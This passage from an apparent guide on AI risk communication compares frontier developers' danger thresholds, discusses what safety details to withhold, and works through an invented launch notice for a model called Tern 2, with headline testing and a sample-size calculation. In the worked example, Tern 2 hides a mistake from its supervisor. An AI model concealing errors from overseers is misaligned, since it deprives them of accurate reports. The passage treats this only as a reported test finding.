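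Real numbers are much harder to find. Anterola and colleagues start their cybersecurity estimate from worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and describe their other inputs as illustrative. They found that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the extra harm expected, so a model could meet OpenAI's without meeting Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number. They had more success with automated AI research, where a threshold based on the speed of AI progress could cover all three companies.

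Volcanologists have not agreed on a worldwide scale either. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the association of volcano observatories (WOVO), cites differences in volcanoes, monitoring equipment and the needs of local people. The exception is the aviation colour code, which covers one hazard for pilots who cross many borders. AI companies might also do best to start a shared scale with a single danger. Until they have one, a writer should not suggest that one company's level matches another's.

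### How much detail to publish

Experts on terror alerts disagreed about how much the public should know. According to GAO, a government health adviser feared that too much information would cause panic and too little would cause apathy. Other specialists replied that official warnings almost never give people too much information and that mass panic is very rare.

The better reason for an AI developer to withhold details is that some would help attackers. A developer shouldn't publish the steps its model got right in a weapons test, a software flaw that nobody has fixed, or a working method of getting past its filters. It can usually publish the threat, the kind of test, the model's score, and the score that would have changed its decision.

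McCaslin and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal, with 28 criteria and a three-page template. Developers would state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they set those thresholds before the test. They would also report how many times they ran the test, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer would give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

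The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and it grades how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are. A company could get full marks for candidly describing a poor test, but outsiders could then see that the test was poor.

### A worked example

Imagine a company called Pellworth with a new model, Tern 2. In tests, people with no hacking experience got further with the model's help in a simulated attack on a water plant, but not far enough to settle whether they could succeed in a real one. In an unrelated test, Tern 2 hid a mistake from its supervisor. Pellworth's first draft reads:

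> Pellworth is launching Tern 2 under Level 3, our highest level of protection to date. Extensive safety testing found significant new capabilities and some concerning behaviours. In one case, the model concealed an error from its supervisor. We are applying Level 3 protections as a precaution.

Every sentence may be true, but the only specific finding is the wrong one. A reporter could reasonably produce either of these headlines:

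- "AI firm locks down new model after it deceived its supervisor"
- "New AI hits Level 3 danger rating"

A clearer version would read:

> Tern 2 may be able to help people with no hacking experience break into the computers that run water plants. Our tests neither showed this nor ruled it out, and our safety framework requires stronger safeguards in that situation. From today, filters block requests for help with attacks on industrial equipment, and we have made the model harder to steal. The filters will sometimes block legitimate security work. They do not stop other kinds of misuse or change how Tern 2 itself behaves. In a separate test, Tern 2 hid a mistake from its supervisor. That result did not affect this decision. Chapter 5 of our system card describes it and the extra training we gave the model in response. Our chief executive made the decision on 2 March, on the advice of our safety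 committee. We will review it by 1 June, after a larger trial with untrained volunteers, and publish the outcome. If the trial shows that Tern 2 gives them little help, we will remove the filters. We call these measures Level 3 safeguards, the third of four levels, which describe safeguards rather than models.

This version might lead to different headlines:

- "Pellworth limits new AI that may help amateurs attack water plants"
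- "Maker of Tern 2 can't rule out hacking risk, adds filters"

An editor could still drop the "may", and a headline about water plants is about as frightening as one about a deceitful machine. But readers would at least fear the danger that the filters address.

Pellworth can publish the third paragraph only if it is true. If the safety committee gave any weight to the hidden mistake, Pellworth has to say so in the notice. A company that is unsure should check the committee's records before it denies a connection.

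### Testing the notice

The people who write a notice already know the reason for the decision, so they are poor judges of whether the notice is clear. A quick check is to ask a few people outside the company to each read the draft and write a headline for it. If two of them mention a hidden mistake, the draft needs work.

To compare versions properly, Pellworth would recruit people who resemble its readers and show each of them one version at random. It would then take the text away and ask, "Why did the company add these safeguards?" Readers should answer in their own words, because a list of options would suggest causes they had not thought of. Two people who don't know which version each reader saw would mark the answers. A correct answer mentions the risk of people using the model for hacking and does not give the hidden mistake as a reason.

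Suppose 40% of readers answer correctly after the vague notice, and Pellworth hopes that the clear one will raise this to 60%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (the test's "power"), and at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference in either direction when none exists. Those two choices give the standard multipliers 0.84 and 1.96. The average of 40% and 60% is 50%, so the number of readers needed for each version is:

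(1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

Testing two versions therefore takes about 194 readers in total, which an online survey can reach in a day or so. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a rise from 40% to 50%, would take about 388 readers per version.

The same method can help Pellworth decide whether to mention the unrelated finding. Pellworth could test the clear notice with and without its third paragraph. It should first show every reader a short news item about the hidden mistake, because many would see one in real life. Otherwise, the version without the paragraph would have an unfair advantage, because its readers would never have heard of the mistake.

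A second question should be whether the company had confirmed that the model could do this or had been unable to rule it out. A notice can convey the danger and still leave most readers thinking that the company had confirmed it.

An urgent decision may leave no time for any of this. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after it reached its conclusion. A developer can prepare by testing a template on an invented model, then fill in the real facts when it needs to make an announcement.

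### Advice for reporters, and for correcting an error

Reporters can avoid most mistakes with a few habits:

- Put the danger in the headline instead of the level or the strangest test result.
- Keep "may" and "cannot rule out", including in the headline.
- Use "after" only if the first event helped to cause the second.
- Ask the company which finding would have changed its decision, and whether its framework required the step.
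- If the company gives two reasons, say which measures follow from each.

When a story gives the wrong reason, the correction should give the right one, because people let go of a false cause more easily when they have a true one to replace it. A correction that says only "Pellworth's safeguards were not a response to deception" leaves readers wondering what the safeguards were for. A better correction would say, "Pellworth added filters to Tern 2 because it could not rule out that the model would help untrained people attack water plants. An earlier version of this article wrongly said the reason was a test in which the model hid a mistake."

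The outlet should also change the headline and post the correction wherever it promoted the story. The developer should contact the outlet the same day, and correct its own executives if they made a mistake. It should be just as quick to correct errors in its favor, such as a report that the new filters have made the model safe.
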